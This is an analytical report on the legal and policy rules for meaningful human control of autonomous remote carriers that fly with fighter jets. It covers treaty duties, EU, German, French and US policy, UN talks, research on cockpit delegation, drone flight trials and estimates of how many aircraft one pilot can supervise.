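The law of armed conflict applies to remote carriers just as it does to rifles. The attacker's main duties are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. France, Germany and Spain are parties to it. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and accepts the basic duties as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) names the duties that matter most in an attack:

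- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may attack only the combatants and military objects.
- **Proportionality.** They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** They must do everything feasible to check the target and to spare civilians, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

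Because these duties fall on people and not on the carrier, its designers have to ask whether the people who use it can still comply with them.

For distinction, engineers can measure how often the software mislabels a vehicle, but the law sets no permitted error rate, and the same software can do well in one place and badly in another. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of radar trucks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. In an area with one radar truck and 39 other vehicles, it will wrongly flag about two vehicles on average, so a flagged vehicle has roughly a one in three chance of being the radar truck. With only four other vehicles, the chance rises above four in five. A pilot who knows only the 95 per cent figure cannot tell how likely a flagged vehicle is to be the radar truck.

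Proportionality is harder still, because software can estimate how many people are in the houses near the truck but cannot look up the military advantage of destroying the radar. That advantage may be large if transport aircraft are due to pass within the hour, and small if planners have rerouted them. There is also no common unit for measuring civilian harm against military advantage. Engineers can test a substitute, such as a minimum distance from houses that a commander has approved, and the commander is then responsible for whether it suits the mission.

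The duty to call off an attack raises the question of who has to notice the problem. In the radar example, the pilot cannot call off the attack during the 90-second break in the link. A lawyer could argue that the pilot did everything feasible, since "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. But the mission's planners knew that links fail and could have given the carrier an instruction for that case. A crew can test this part of the duty fairly easily by cutting the link in a trial, moving the target and seeing what the carrier does.

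The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that autonomous weapons make compliance harder because users struggle to predict and limit their effects, Anews reports.

### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so it covers a carrier that Germany buys abroad as well as one that German companies build.

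No international body checks these reviews, and states need not publish them. The partners in a shared carrier would each conduct their own and might reach different results. An auditor can easily establish that a review took place, but its quality depends on the trials behind it, because the treaty prescribes no method and the lawyers have to rely on engineers for evidence of what the carrier does.

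It is also unclear how much a state may change a weapon's software before the weapon counts as new. This is a serious problem for an aircraft whose owner wants to replace the mission autonomy software often and quickly.

### The European Defence Fund clause

European Union legislation requires meaningful human control, but only as a condition of funding. Regulation (EU) 2021/697 set up the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint defence research and development. Under Article 10(6), the Fund may not support the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in "strikes against humans". The article makes an exception for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

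The clause binds the European Commission, which runs the Fund, and the companies and institutes that apply for its money. A government that pays for a carrier out of its own budget can ignore the clause.

The word "possibility" sets a rather low standard, since a carrier with a veto button would seem to meet it even if no pilot ever had time to press the button. Because the requirement is limited to strikes against humans, a manufacturer could argue that a carrier attacking a radar truck strikes an object, even though the attack will probably kill the crew. The exception also does not define "defensive", a word that air forces have applied to attacks on air-defence radars on the grounds that the radars threaten their aircraft.

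An engineer could test whether the veto works and how long the pilot has to use it. But the article gives no measure of whether the resulting control is meaningful, and the Commission has to decide on a grant before there is an aircraft to test.

### German and French policy for a shared aircraft

Brig. Gen. Gerald Funke, who led the FCAS project in the German defence ministry, wrote that Germany would accept no technical concept that allowed a system to authorise a person's death "solely on the basis of the logic of an algorithm". He added that only people would decide and bear responsibility for the consequences. Aviation Today quotes him in its report on an expert panel set up by Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE to discuss the responsible use of new technology in FCAS. The German coalition government that took office in 2021 also rejected lethal autonomous weapons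 that are wholly outside human control.

Neither statement is law, but Funke spoke for a customer, and a company that ignores what its customer refuses to accept may be unable to sell its aircraft. The word "solely" is difficult for its engineers to interpret. Funke clearly ruled out a carrier that finds and kills people without any human decision. It is less clear whether he would have accepted one whose pilot authorises strikes for the next hour on any air-defence radar in the box, while an algorithm determines which radar crew is killed.

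In April 2021, France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, distinguished between fully and partly autonomous lethal weapon systems. It advised France to renounce fully autonomous systems, which can change their own operating rules, including those for attacking targets, and can act without a commander first assessing the situation. Florence Parly, the minister at the time, had already refused in 2019 to leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine.

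The committee accepted partly autonomous systems under conditions. A commander who has assessed the situation may delegate identification, classification, interception and even engagement to the machine, within limits of time and space. This is only advice, but parts of it are easier to test than Funke's sentence, because engineers can check whether a carrier stays inside its limits and whether its software can alter them. The advice also leaves considerable room for autonomy. France gave up little by renouncing weapons that rewrite their own rules, because few commanders would want them.

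Ulrike Franke, an expert panel member from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, described France as "more open" to military AI and autonomous weapons and Germany as "more cautious". The two countries could therefore disagree about whether a pilot's consent to any radar in the box is enough. French officials could classify the carrier as partly autonomous, since a commander had set the area and the hour, while German officials who took Funke at his word might insist on consent to each target. The two air forces would then want the same aircraft to behave differently.

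According to Aviation Today, Thomas Grohs, the chief architect of FCAS at Airbus, proposed a modular design in which each user could load neural networks that fit its own ethical understanding. This would let the partners share an airframe without agreeing on ethics, but every version would need its own tests and weapons review. The design could also cause confusion in a mixed formation, where a German pilot who is used to approving each target might take over a French remote carrier that has permission to choose among targets.

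Putting national differences in a separate set of permissions would probably be safer than building them into the neural networks. A radar truck looks the same to French and German sensors, and an inspector can read a rule such as "wait for consent to each target" far more easily than a network's millions of numbers. Franke suggested that the partners might instead agree on red lines for machine decisions, or on how much autonomy each subsystem could have. The joint fighter project collapsed before they had to use any of these solutions. The problem will return if French and German forces buy the same remote carrier.

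### The American directive

American policy is more detailed. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the whole department, including the armed services, and applies to manufacturers through their contracts with the department. Weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though the directive does not define "appropriate".

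Its glossary is more useful to an engineer. The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group may be a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once activated, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it.

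These definitions help interpret the Air Force's promise, made after the July missile test, that a human operator will decide on every weapon release. If the pilot consents to a strike on one truck, the carrier is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the pilot consents to strikes on any air-defence radar in the designated area, it is acting as an autonomous one, even though a pilot gave the order. Testers can tell which by presenting the carrier with a radar the pilot has not selected and seeing whether it attacks.

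Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the services field them. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

The four carriers in the radar example would come under quite different rules:

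- The two sensor carriers are unarmed, and the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. Their labels nevertheless shape the pilot's choice of target, so one could argue that their software belongs to the armed carrier's weapon system.
- The jammer may select radars and jam them by itself without senior review, because it uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.
- The armed carrier escapes senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to select its own targets. There is a separate exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment such as missiles. The 2012 edition had limited its exemption for defensive weapons to crewed installations and platforms.

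Much of the directive concerns testing. Weapons must work as expected against enemies who adapt. The pilot's display must show the system's status and make clear which actions the pilot has to perform and which the machine will. Engineers can test the display by asking trained pilots in a simulator what the carrier is about to do.

Other passages in the directive are too vague to test as written. Designers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but the directive gives no figure. A previously approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms "substantially differ", and it is debatable whether putting a new supplier's mission autonomy into an old airframe meets that condition. The directive requires officials to oversee the writing of "concrete, testable requirements", so its drafters evidently knew that more detail was needed.

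### The rule on lost communications

The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications degraded or failed, such a weapon must not "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised operator had not already selected. Testers could apply this rule almost as written, by cutting the link and presenting the carrier with a new target.

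The policy paragraphs and review criteria of the 2023 edition no longer contain that rule, so a designer now has to infer from definitions what the 2012 edition stated in one sentence. The practical change is smaller than it looks, because a semi-autonomous weapon may still engage only what an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. A carrier designed to pick new targets after losing its link therefore counts as autonomous and normally needs senior review. Under the 2012 edition, too, senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside the rule.

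The old rule would not have prevented the dangerous shot in the radar example, because the pilot had selected the truck before the link failed. A more relevant provision requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a timeframe and geographic area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. The 2012 edition mentioned only the timeframe, so the current one is stricter about a truck that drives off towards a village.

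A carrier without a link cannot get further input, so it must break off once the truck leaves the intended area. This requires someone to have programmed that area into the carrier, for example as a circle of 500 metres around the truck's position at the moment of consent, valid for 60 seconds. The directive gives no such numbers, so the services have to set them for each aircraft and mission.

The 2023 text may be replaced, because President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September, and requires a review every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 edition still seems to be the latest public edition.

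The memorandum hints at what the revision might contain, calling for fewer barriers to the rapid deployment of AI but also for systems that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A drone that fires unless the pilot vetoes the shot could meet that definition, even if the pilot never consents to a shot. The new Autonomous Warfare Command will need to know which rules apply. The Pentagon is setting it up now, and it is due to reach an initial operating capability by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

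### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official guide to how American forces decide what to attack. It did not release the document, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used for remote carriers, that is a move from consent to veto. It also states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which might remove the veto as well.

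The document is more cautious elsewhere, warning against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. The reply therefore gives no assurance about the remote carriers that will enter service over the next decade. It also doesn't specify which decisions count as critical.

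Doctrine guides commanders and their staffs but does not approve weapons, so a carrier that starts attacks under human monitoring would still need senior review under the 2023 directive. Engineers can hardly test a forecast, but designers who read it will probably leave room in their software for a veto mode that nobody has yet authorised.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

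On 5 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a report after three years of work. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), it describes lethal autonomous weapons as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and strike a target without human intervention. The reference to several weapons matters for remote carriers because a manufacturer could otherwise claim that if one carrier found the target and another fired, neither was an autonomous weapon.

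The report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). This wording combines the campaigners' term, "control", with the Americans' term, "judgment". It is less certain whether the report qualifies them with "meaningful" or a similar word. In Watson's German-language article *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign Stop Killer Robots, described the report as confirming the need for "wesentliche" (substantial) human control. Watson added that the experts had not published the text.

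Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes in the final days, and that the final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These terms were useful to engineers because they are closer to being measurable than "control" is. The American position is a little odd, because the Pentagon's own directive requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain.

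The parties then held a review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The compromise gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), while the ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

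The two years end in 2028. If a treaty does come, it will probably apply to remote carriers whose basic design is already settled.

### Force and testability compared

| Source | Binding force | Demand | Could an engineer test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binds states and their forces, by treaty or custom | Distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack | Partly: error rates and reactions to a cancelled attack, but not proportionality itself |
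| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Binds the parties, which include France, Germany and Spain but not the United States | A legal review of each new weapon | An auditor can check that it took place; its quality depends on the trials |
| European Defence Fund, Article 10(6) | Binds the Commission and applicants for its money | The possibility of meaningful human control in strikes against humans | The veto, yes; "meaningful", no |
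| General Funke's statement | A political commitment by a customer | No death authorised solely by an algorithm | Only after someone defines "solely" |
| French Defence Ethics Committee, 2021 | Advice to the minister | No fully autonomous lethal systems; limits and a commander's assessment for partly autonomous ones | The limits, yes; the quality of the assessment, hardly |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition | Binds the U.S. Department of Defense; revision ordered in June 2026 | Appropriate human judgment; attacks only within the intended time and area; senior review of most autonomous weapons | Largely, once the services supply numbers |
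| Joint targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Guides American commanders | Commanders stay responsible; AI may initiate actions under human monitoring in future | No |
| UN expert report, September 2026 | None yet; a further mandate runs to 2028 | Human control and judgment, as needed to comply with the law | Not as it stands |

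## How a pilot delegates tasks to remote carriers

A pilot delegates by giving a remote carrier a task and letting it decide how to do it, within stated limits. The pilot can delegate very little, such as holding a heading, or most of a mission. How much the carrier decides depends partly on the order, since a pilot can send the same armed carrier, with the same software, against one particular truck or any radar in a defined area.

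### Levels of delegation

| Level | The pilot decides | The machine decides | An order in the radar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Heading, height and speed from moment to moment, and every use of sensors and weapons | How to move the control surfaces | "Turn left to 270 degrees" |
| Waypoints | The route, and what to do at each point | How to fly safely from point to point | "Fly along the four sides of the box with the sensor on" |
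| Single task | What to do, to which object, and any special conditions | The route, the exact timing and the sensor settings | "Strike this truck from the north with one missile" |
| Play | Which rehearsed manoeuvre to use, and where | Which carrier takes which part, and how to adapt the manoeuvre to the situation | "Run the radar hunt in this box" |
| Mission goal | The result and the limits | Which tasks will achieve the result and, unless the limits prevent it, which targets to attack | "Keep this corridor free of air-defence radars for an hour" |

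The word "play" comes from team sports, where a coach calls a practised move by name and the players adapt it to their opponents' positions. Christopher Miller, Raja Parasuraman and other American researchers applied the idea to drones under the name Playbook. *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) describes FLEX-IT, an experimental interface that builds on Playbook and lets an operator do anything from steering one vehicle by hand to calling plays.

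A pilot can call a play quickly because its designers made most of the decisions on the ground. This becomes a problem when the play includes an attack. A play called "locate and strike" could take a carrier from the first radar signal to weapon launch without separate consent, unless its designers had built in a stop before the launch.

The level of delegation does not determine who has the last word on a particular decision. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten-step scale from 1978 covers this, and Dudek (2025) reproduces it in his dissertation on directing drones from a fighter, *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*. At step five, the computer picks an action but needs the person's consent to carry it out. At step six, it acts unless the person vetoes the action. At step ten, it acts when it calculates that action is necessary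 and informs the person only if it calculates that this is necessary too.

Dudek points out that the scale covers only the choice between actions, not software that gathers or analyses information. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore rated automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In the radar example, software could do nearly all the searching, sorting and flying while the pilot still decided whether to attack. It could also attack on its own after people had found and identified the target without its help.

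### NATO's five levels of interoperability

Military documents often use another set of levels. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for communication between drones and their control stations, defines five levels of interoperability:

1. The user receives the drone's data indirectly, through another station.
2. The user receives sensor data directly from the drone.
3. The user also controls the payload, for example by pointing a camera, while someone else controls the aircraft.
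4. The user controls the aircraft in flight, but not its launch and recovery.
5. The user controls the aircraft from launch to recovery.

These levels describe access to the aircraft. They help planners check whether a French cockpit can receive pictures from a German drone, or whether one station can hand a drone over to another. Fichefeux's *Future Combat Air System* describes such a handover, which Airbus tried in November 2022. An A400M transport released a drone, and a ground station took control of it and later landed it.

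A pilot with level 4 access might steer the armed carrier by hand, consent to a strike on one truck, or send the carrier after any radar in the box. All three have the same NATO level, although the pilot selects the target in the first two and software selects it in the third. A higher level also does not mean better judgment over force. A fighter pilot has little use for level 5, since ground crews can launch and land the carriers. Having to land them too would add to the pilot's workload without providing any more information about the truck.

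Access still matters, because a pilot who only receives pictures cannot stop an attack. An air force that reports level 4 has shown that its pilot can send the carrier an order, but not how much the order leaves the machine to decide.

### Task-based guidance in Munich

The best-documented work on delegation from a fighter cockpit comes from Axel Schulte's group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a university of the German armed forces. In the group's method, called task-based guidance, the pilot gives each drone tasks such as "investigate" or "engage", and onboard software turns the tasks into commands for the autopilot, sensors and weapons.

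The group had also considered giving the drones more autonomy. In earlier simulator trials, up to five drones received one complex team task and negotiated who would do what. Heilemann and colleagues report that this much autonomy tended to weaken the pilots' grasp of the situation and their ability to control the drones, and made the pilots complacent. Dudek rejected delegation by goals for a similar reason. It would save the pilot work, but could make the drones' behaviour harder to understand and the drones therefore harder to lead.

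In Dudek's design the pilot starts every delegation, and the planning software helps to formulate, distribute and check tasks. Dudek decided against letting the software issue tasks on its own initiative. Earlier studies had found that such help could improve performance and reduce the pilot's workload, but some of the software's actions were superfluous or conflicted with what the pilot was trying to do.

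In the radar example, the pilot first taps the truck on the map. A circular menu shows the tasks possible for it, and the pilot chooses "engage". Each task has a type, a target, a success criterion and parameters. The pilot must supply the type and target, and the software fills in the rest unless the pilot changes them. For an attack on a ground target, the parameters include the direction of attack, the release distance, the number of weapons and the fuse setting. The pilot might choose a direction that keeps the missile's path away from the village.

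The success criterion for a task can affect the use of force. Dudek lists two for this kind of attack: the weapon has been released, or someone has verified that the target was destroyed. Under the second, a miss leaves the task unfinished while the armed carrier still has another missile, so the designers have to decide whether the original order covers a second shot. A pilot who wants to be asked again could set the number of weapons to one, provided the software applies that limit to the whole task and not to each pass.

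Next, the software works out which aircraft should carry out the task and when. The pilot can leave both choices to it, name the aircraft, fix the task's place in that aircraft's sequence, or set an exact time. In the example, only one carrier has missiles, so it must make the strike, but the jammer must be in position before the armed carrier comes within the radar's range. If the pilot has ordered the jamming as a separate task and linked it to the strike, the planner can calculate the flying times and delay the strike until the jammer is ready. The pilot could also order a team task, which the planner would split into tasks for individual aircraft.

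The pilot then reviews the result. The planner makes its changes in a copy of the mission plan, so the carriers keep following the old plan until the pilot activates the new one. At that moment the software also checks the task for faults. Dudek programmed it to warn the pilot when, for example, the settings for an attack would endanger neutral objects or a reconnaissance drone would fly above a layer of cloud. The pilot can accept a suggested correction if there is one, change the task by hand, or keep the original task. The last option leaves the decision with the pilot, but it also allows a pilot in a hurry to overrule a correct warning.

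After activation, the carrier works only on the first unfinished task in its plan, a rule Dudek chose partly so that pilots could follow what the drones were doing. An icon beside each drone on the map shows its current action, and spoken messages announce milestones such as a completed task. Dudek and Schulte proposed more feedback in an earlier paper, *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*. The drone would show its planned actions before starting. On the way it could give reasons for its choices and warn when success became less likely, and afterwards it would report the result and the resources it had used. They consider this possible only if the decision software can generate explanations as it runs, which counts against algorithms that nobody can interpret.

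Some minutes may pass between activating the plan and firing the missile, so the pilot's consent may be outdated by the time the armed carrier reaches its launch point. The carrier could request consent again just before launch. It could do so with the query in Dudek's system, which a drone sends when it needs a decision that its tasks and rules do not cover, such as whether to attack an aircraft that may be hostile.

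### Shortcuts and standing rules

A full review takes time, so the Munich cockpit also has quicker methods. The pilot can say "Blue investigate bravo two", in a fixed word order based on NATO radio codes, and then "accept" once the new plan appears. The pilot can also look at an object and select it with buttons on the stick and throttle. *Comparison of Delegation Methods for Task-Based UAV Guidance* (Dudek and Schulte, 2023) tested touchscreen, voice and gaze control with ten participants. The touchscreen was fastest on average and the number of errors differed only slightly, but participants who could choose mostly used voice.

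Touchscreen gestures are meant to be the quickest method and skip the review. In the simplest mode, the pilot indicates only a target, and the software infers the type of task from the target's identity and state. The task goes to the front of the queue. The automatic check for faults still applies, but it covers only the faults its programmers anticipated. For a reconnaissance task, the added speed seems to justify skipping the review. With a target such as a truck, however, the pilot would have to remember whether the gesture currently means "look at it" or "destroy it", so an air force could sensibly exclude attacks from this mode.

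Pilots can also set standing rules for what a drone does when it has no task or when a missile approaches. These rules apply regardless of the current task and have no time limit. An idle drone can hold its position and attack enemy aircraft nearby, or it can accompany another member of the team and automatically attack aircraft that threaten it. Ticking the box for automatic attack delegates both critical functions, perhaps an hour before any enemy appears. The pilot may therefore have to review a task carefully before a drone photographs a building, but make no further decision before it shoots at an aircraft. The prototype is a research simulator and was not intended to set rules of engagement, but it shows that an assessment of the pilot's control has to include the settings page as well as the order to attack.

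### What the simulator trials found

Heilemann and colleagues tested the planner with eight experienced German Air Force crew members, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado. The crew members flew two missions with the planner and two in which they arranged the tasks themselves. The planner saved an average of 0.9 seconds per task. This average probably understates the benefit because it excludes delegations that took longer than 20 seconds, many more of which occurred with manual planning. The difference was much clearer when a new task affected others in the plan.

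The crews made three errors when planning by hand and two when using the planner. They took about 180 seconds to find and correct the errors made by hand and about 20 seconds for those made with the planner, because the planner flagged the conflict. Five errors are too few to establish a rate, but this explanation for the difference is plausible.

The planner also broke team tasks down into 105 tasks for single aircraft. Three pilots reassigned nine of these, all of which the planner had given to the pilot's own fighter. Heilemann and colleagues take this as evidence that pilots can spot and correct a bad assignment. It could equally mean that the pilots looked closely at assignments that gave them extra work and let the others pass. The trial cannot distinguish between the two because it included no deliberate faults in the planner or the drones for the pilots to find. In a second set of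 missions, the pilots trusted the drones so much that they kept monitoring to a minimum, which is reasonable if the drones are reliable but dangerous if they sometimes fail.

Dudek later looked at faults more directly by comparing software that criticises the pilot's own task with software that proposes a solution. Criticism could help pilots notice system errors, but it took longer. He recommends choosing between the two for each application. For an attack near a village, criticism is probably worth the extra seconds, if the pilot has them.

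### What pilots asked for

For *The Next Generation Cockpit*, Weigand and Embacher (2024) interviewed fighter pilots about what they wanted from future cockpits. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer had a list of topics but could follow up on the answers. They coded the transcripts with a technique based on Philipp Mayring's work, grouped the codes into categories and kept those that came up most often. Two of the main categories were uncrewed aircraft and adaptive automation, which takes on more or fewer tasks as circumstances change.

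The pilots expected uncrewed aircraft to add combat power and information and to keep people out of dangerous areas. Their main worry was extra work, and one warned against a lone pilot spending the flight on "micro adjustments". Weigand and Embacher derived the requirement to avoid micromanagement from such answers, because pilots want to manage the aircraft without controlling every small movement. The pilots also insisted on making critical decisions themselves because they thought people were still more creative at it.

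All the pilots wanted to be able to override adaptive automation and wanted its actions to be transparent and predictable. They were willing to hand over tasks as long as the system helped them stay on the loop when they were no longer in the loop. They disagreed about how much an uncrewed aircraft should communicate with them, and Weigand and Embacher drew no firm requirement from those answers.

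Almost all the pilots objected to automation that changes its behaviour in response to physiological measurements of the pilot. One feared it would destroy their awareness of the situation "in a second". Heilemann and colleagues, by contrast, planned to let estimates of the pilot's mental state and workload influence when their planner steps in. This might bring help at the right moment, but it would also make the cockpit less predictable, and the pilots had asked for predictability.

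Interviews record what pilots want, which may differ from what works in flight, and in 2024 hardly any fighter pilot had directed a remote carrier. An engineer also cannot implement "critical decisions stay with the pilot" without a list of those decisions. The list would surely include releasing a weapon, but it is less clear whether the pilots would have included the software's choice of which three of forty vehicles to display.

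### The F-22 flights

Real fighters have begun to delegate some tasks to drones. Fichefeux reports that in June 2021 an operational Eurofighter connected to an Airbus Do-DT25 target drone and gave it tasks. A larger demonstration in 2022 included giving drones new tasks during the mission. The American flights used faster, larger aircraft, and three of those flights involved an F-22.

In October 2025 an F-22 pilot over the Nevada Test and Training Range used a cockpit tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone that General Atomics uses as a stand-in for remote carriers. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that General Atomics paid for the flight and that a vice president of the company has conceded that it is very hard to manage a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons.

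The second flight took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California in February 2026, again with an MQ-20. Government autonomy software and a pilot interface from Autonodyne replaced the tablet arrangement. The pilot sent the drone on combat air patrols, changed its waypoints and had it deal with simulated threats, so the orders covered at least two levels of delegation. The president of General Atomics' aircraft business said that the autonomy had used onboard sensors to make "independent decisions". He did not specify in that statement which decisions he meant, and they could be anything from a turn to the choice of a target.

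In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an actual remote carrier prototype, a single YFQ-44A. The pilot gave broad tactical instructions, and software on the YFQ-44A turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The U.S. Air Force said it would use the data for software integration, further tests and future concepts, ExecutiveGov reported. According to Airforce Technology, it did not disclose which manoeuvres or combat tasks the aircraft performed, or any details of the autonomy software. Neither outlet reports how the commands were worded, how the pilot entered them, or whether the pilot approved each simulated attack.

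Officials called the pilot a "quarterback", a comparison that fits plays quite well but does not establish that the pilot used any. An order to patrol an area and an order to destroy whatever flies into it are both high-level commands, but they leave very different decisions to the machine. The flight shows that a pilot in a single-seat fighter can pass orders to one carrier and have it act on them. It does not show how many carriers the same pilot could supervise.

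High-level commands can also come from outside a cockpit. Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A for more than four hours with software from Collins Aerospace. An operator switched on the autonomy from a ground console, then sent mission-level commands during the flight.

### Whether more delegation means less control

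Meaningful human control mainly concerns the decision to use force. A pilot who delegates steering has less control over the aircraft's path, but can give more attention to that decision.

Suppose the pilot has one minute before the strike, and each of the four carriers needs a three-second correction every 15 seconds. Steering then takes 48 seconds of the minute. The pilot has to consider the truck and the village, and fly the fighter, in the remaining 12 seconds, which come in three-second pieces. A pilot who instead spends 20 seconds delegating the tasks has 40 seconds left in one stretch. These numbers are invented, but the Munich group dismissed direct control of several aircraft for the same reason. Dudek considers it unrealistic for one pilot to lead four aircraft with only conventional autopilots.

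DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a similar division of work in mind for its Air Combat Evolution programme. JAPCC's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that pilots would trust software to fly the aircraft while they decided on the engagement strategy, selected and prioritised targets, and chose the weapon. This delegates a lot to the software but leaves target selection entirely to people.

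Pilots who delegate might not spend the saved time on the attack. The pilots in Munich monitored very little once they trusted the drones, and an air force may use the spare attention to give each pilot more aircraft. The Munich trials compared ways of planning tasks, and none of the pilots steered the drones by hand, so the trials do not prove that delegation improves decisions about force.

The claim is much stronger at the upper levels. A pilot who moves from steering to assigning single tasks gives up decisions about turns and sensor angles, which few pilots would miss, and still picks the truck. Moving on to a play or a mission goal may take away that choice as well. To preserve it, a play can include a stop at which the pilot must select the target, and a commander can attach the same condition to a mission goal. Without the stop, the pilot delegates target selection along with the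 flying, and may not notice because the order was just as easy to give.

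## How many aircraft one pilot can supervise, and when approval is a real decision

Delegation frees some of a pilot's attention, and how an air force should use it depends partly on how many vehicles one person can handle. Researchers have studied that question since the early 2000s. For remote carriers, they also need to know whether that person can still make a proper decision when asked to let one of the vehicles fire.

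### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot can work without help and how long a person needs to deal with it. The usual names for these are neglect time and interaction time, and the formula is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each carrier can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the pilot's attention. While one carrier works alone, the pilot has time to deal with three others, so the fan-out is 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4.

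This estimate allows no time for waiting. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), a set of slides for an MIT course, lists three kinds of waiting. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, wait because the operator has not yet realized that the situation has changed, or wait while the operator understands the problem and solves it. If waiting adds 15 seconds to each interaction, the fan-out falls to 90 ÷ (30 + 15) + 1 = 3.

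Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 per cent. Most of the waiting came from a loss of situation awareness, the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Drones wait longer when the operator does not realise they need help.

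Cummings and Mitchell tested a veto arrangement, in which the software carries on unless the operator objects, and waiting still reduced the predicted capacity by 36 per cent. Rounded down, a 36 per cent cut reduces four vehicles to two, and a 67 per cent cut reduces them to one. The percentages come from a simulation of identical drones that worked independently, so they do not transfer directly to remote carriers. The carriers in the radar example are probably harder to supervise because they depend on each other: if the jammer is late, the armed carrier has to wait too.

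### Flying and fighting at the same time

The formula applies to an operator who only supervises. In the example without waiting, each carrier takes 30 seconds out of every 120, or a quarter of the pilot's time, so four carriers take all of it. A pilot who needs half the time to fly the fighter, watch for threats and talk on the radio can supervise only two.

The formula also uses averages, but the demands of an air battle tend to come at the same time. For ten minutes the four carriers may need almost no attention. Then the radar switches on, both sensor carriers report it, the jammer needs a new position, the armed carrier requests consent, and the radar's missiles threaten the fighter.

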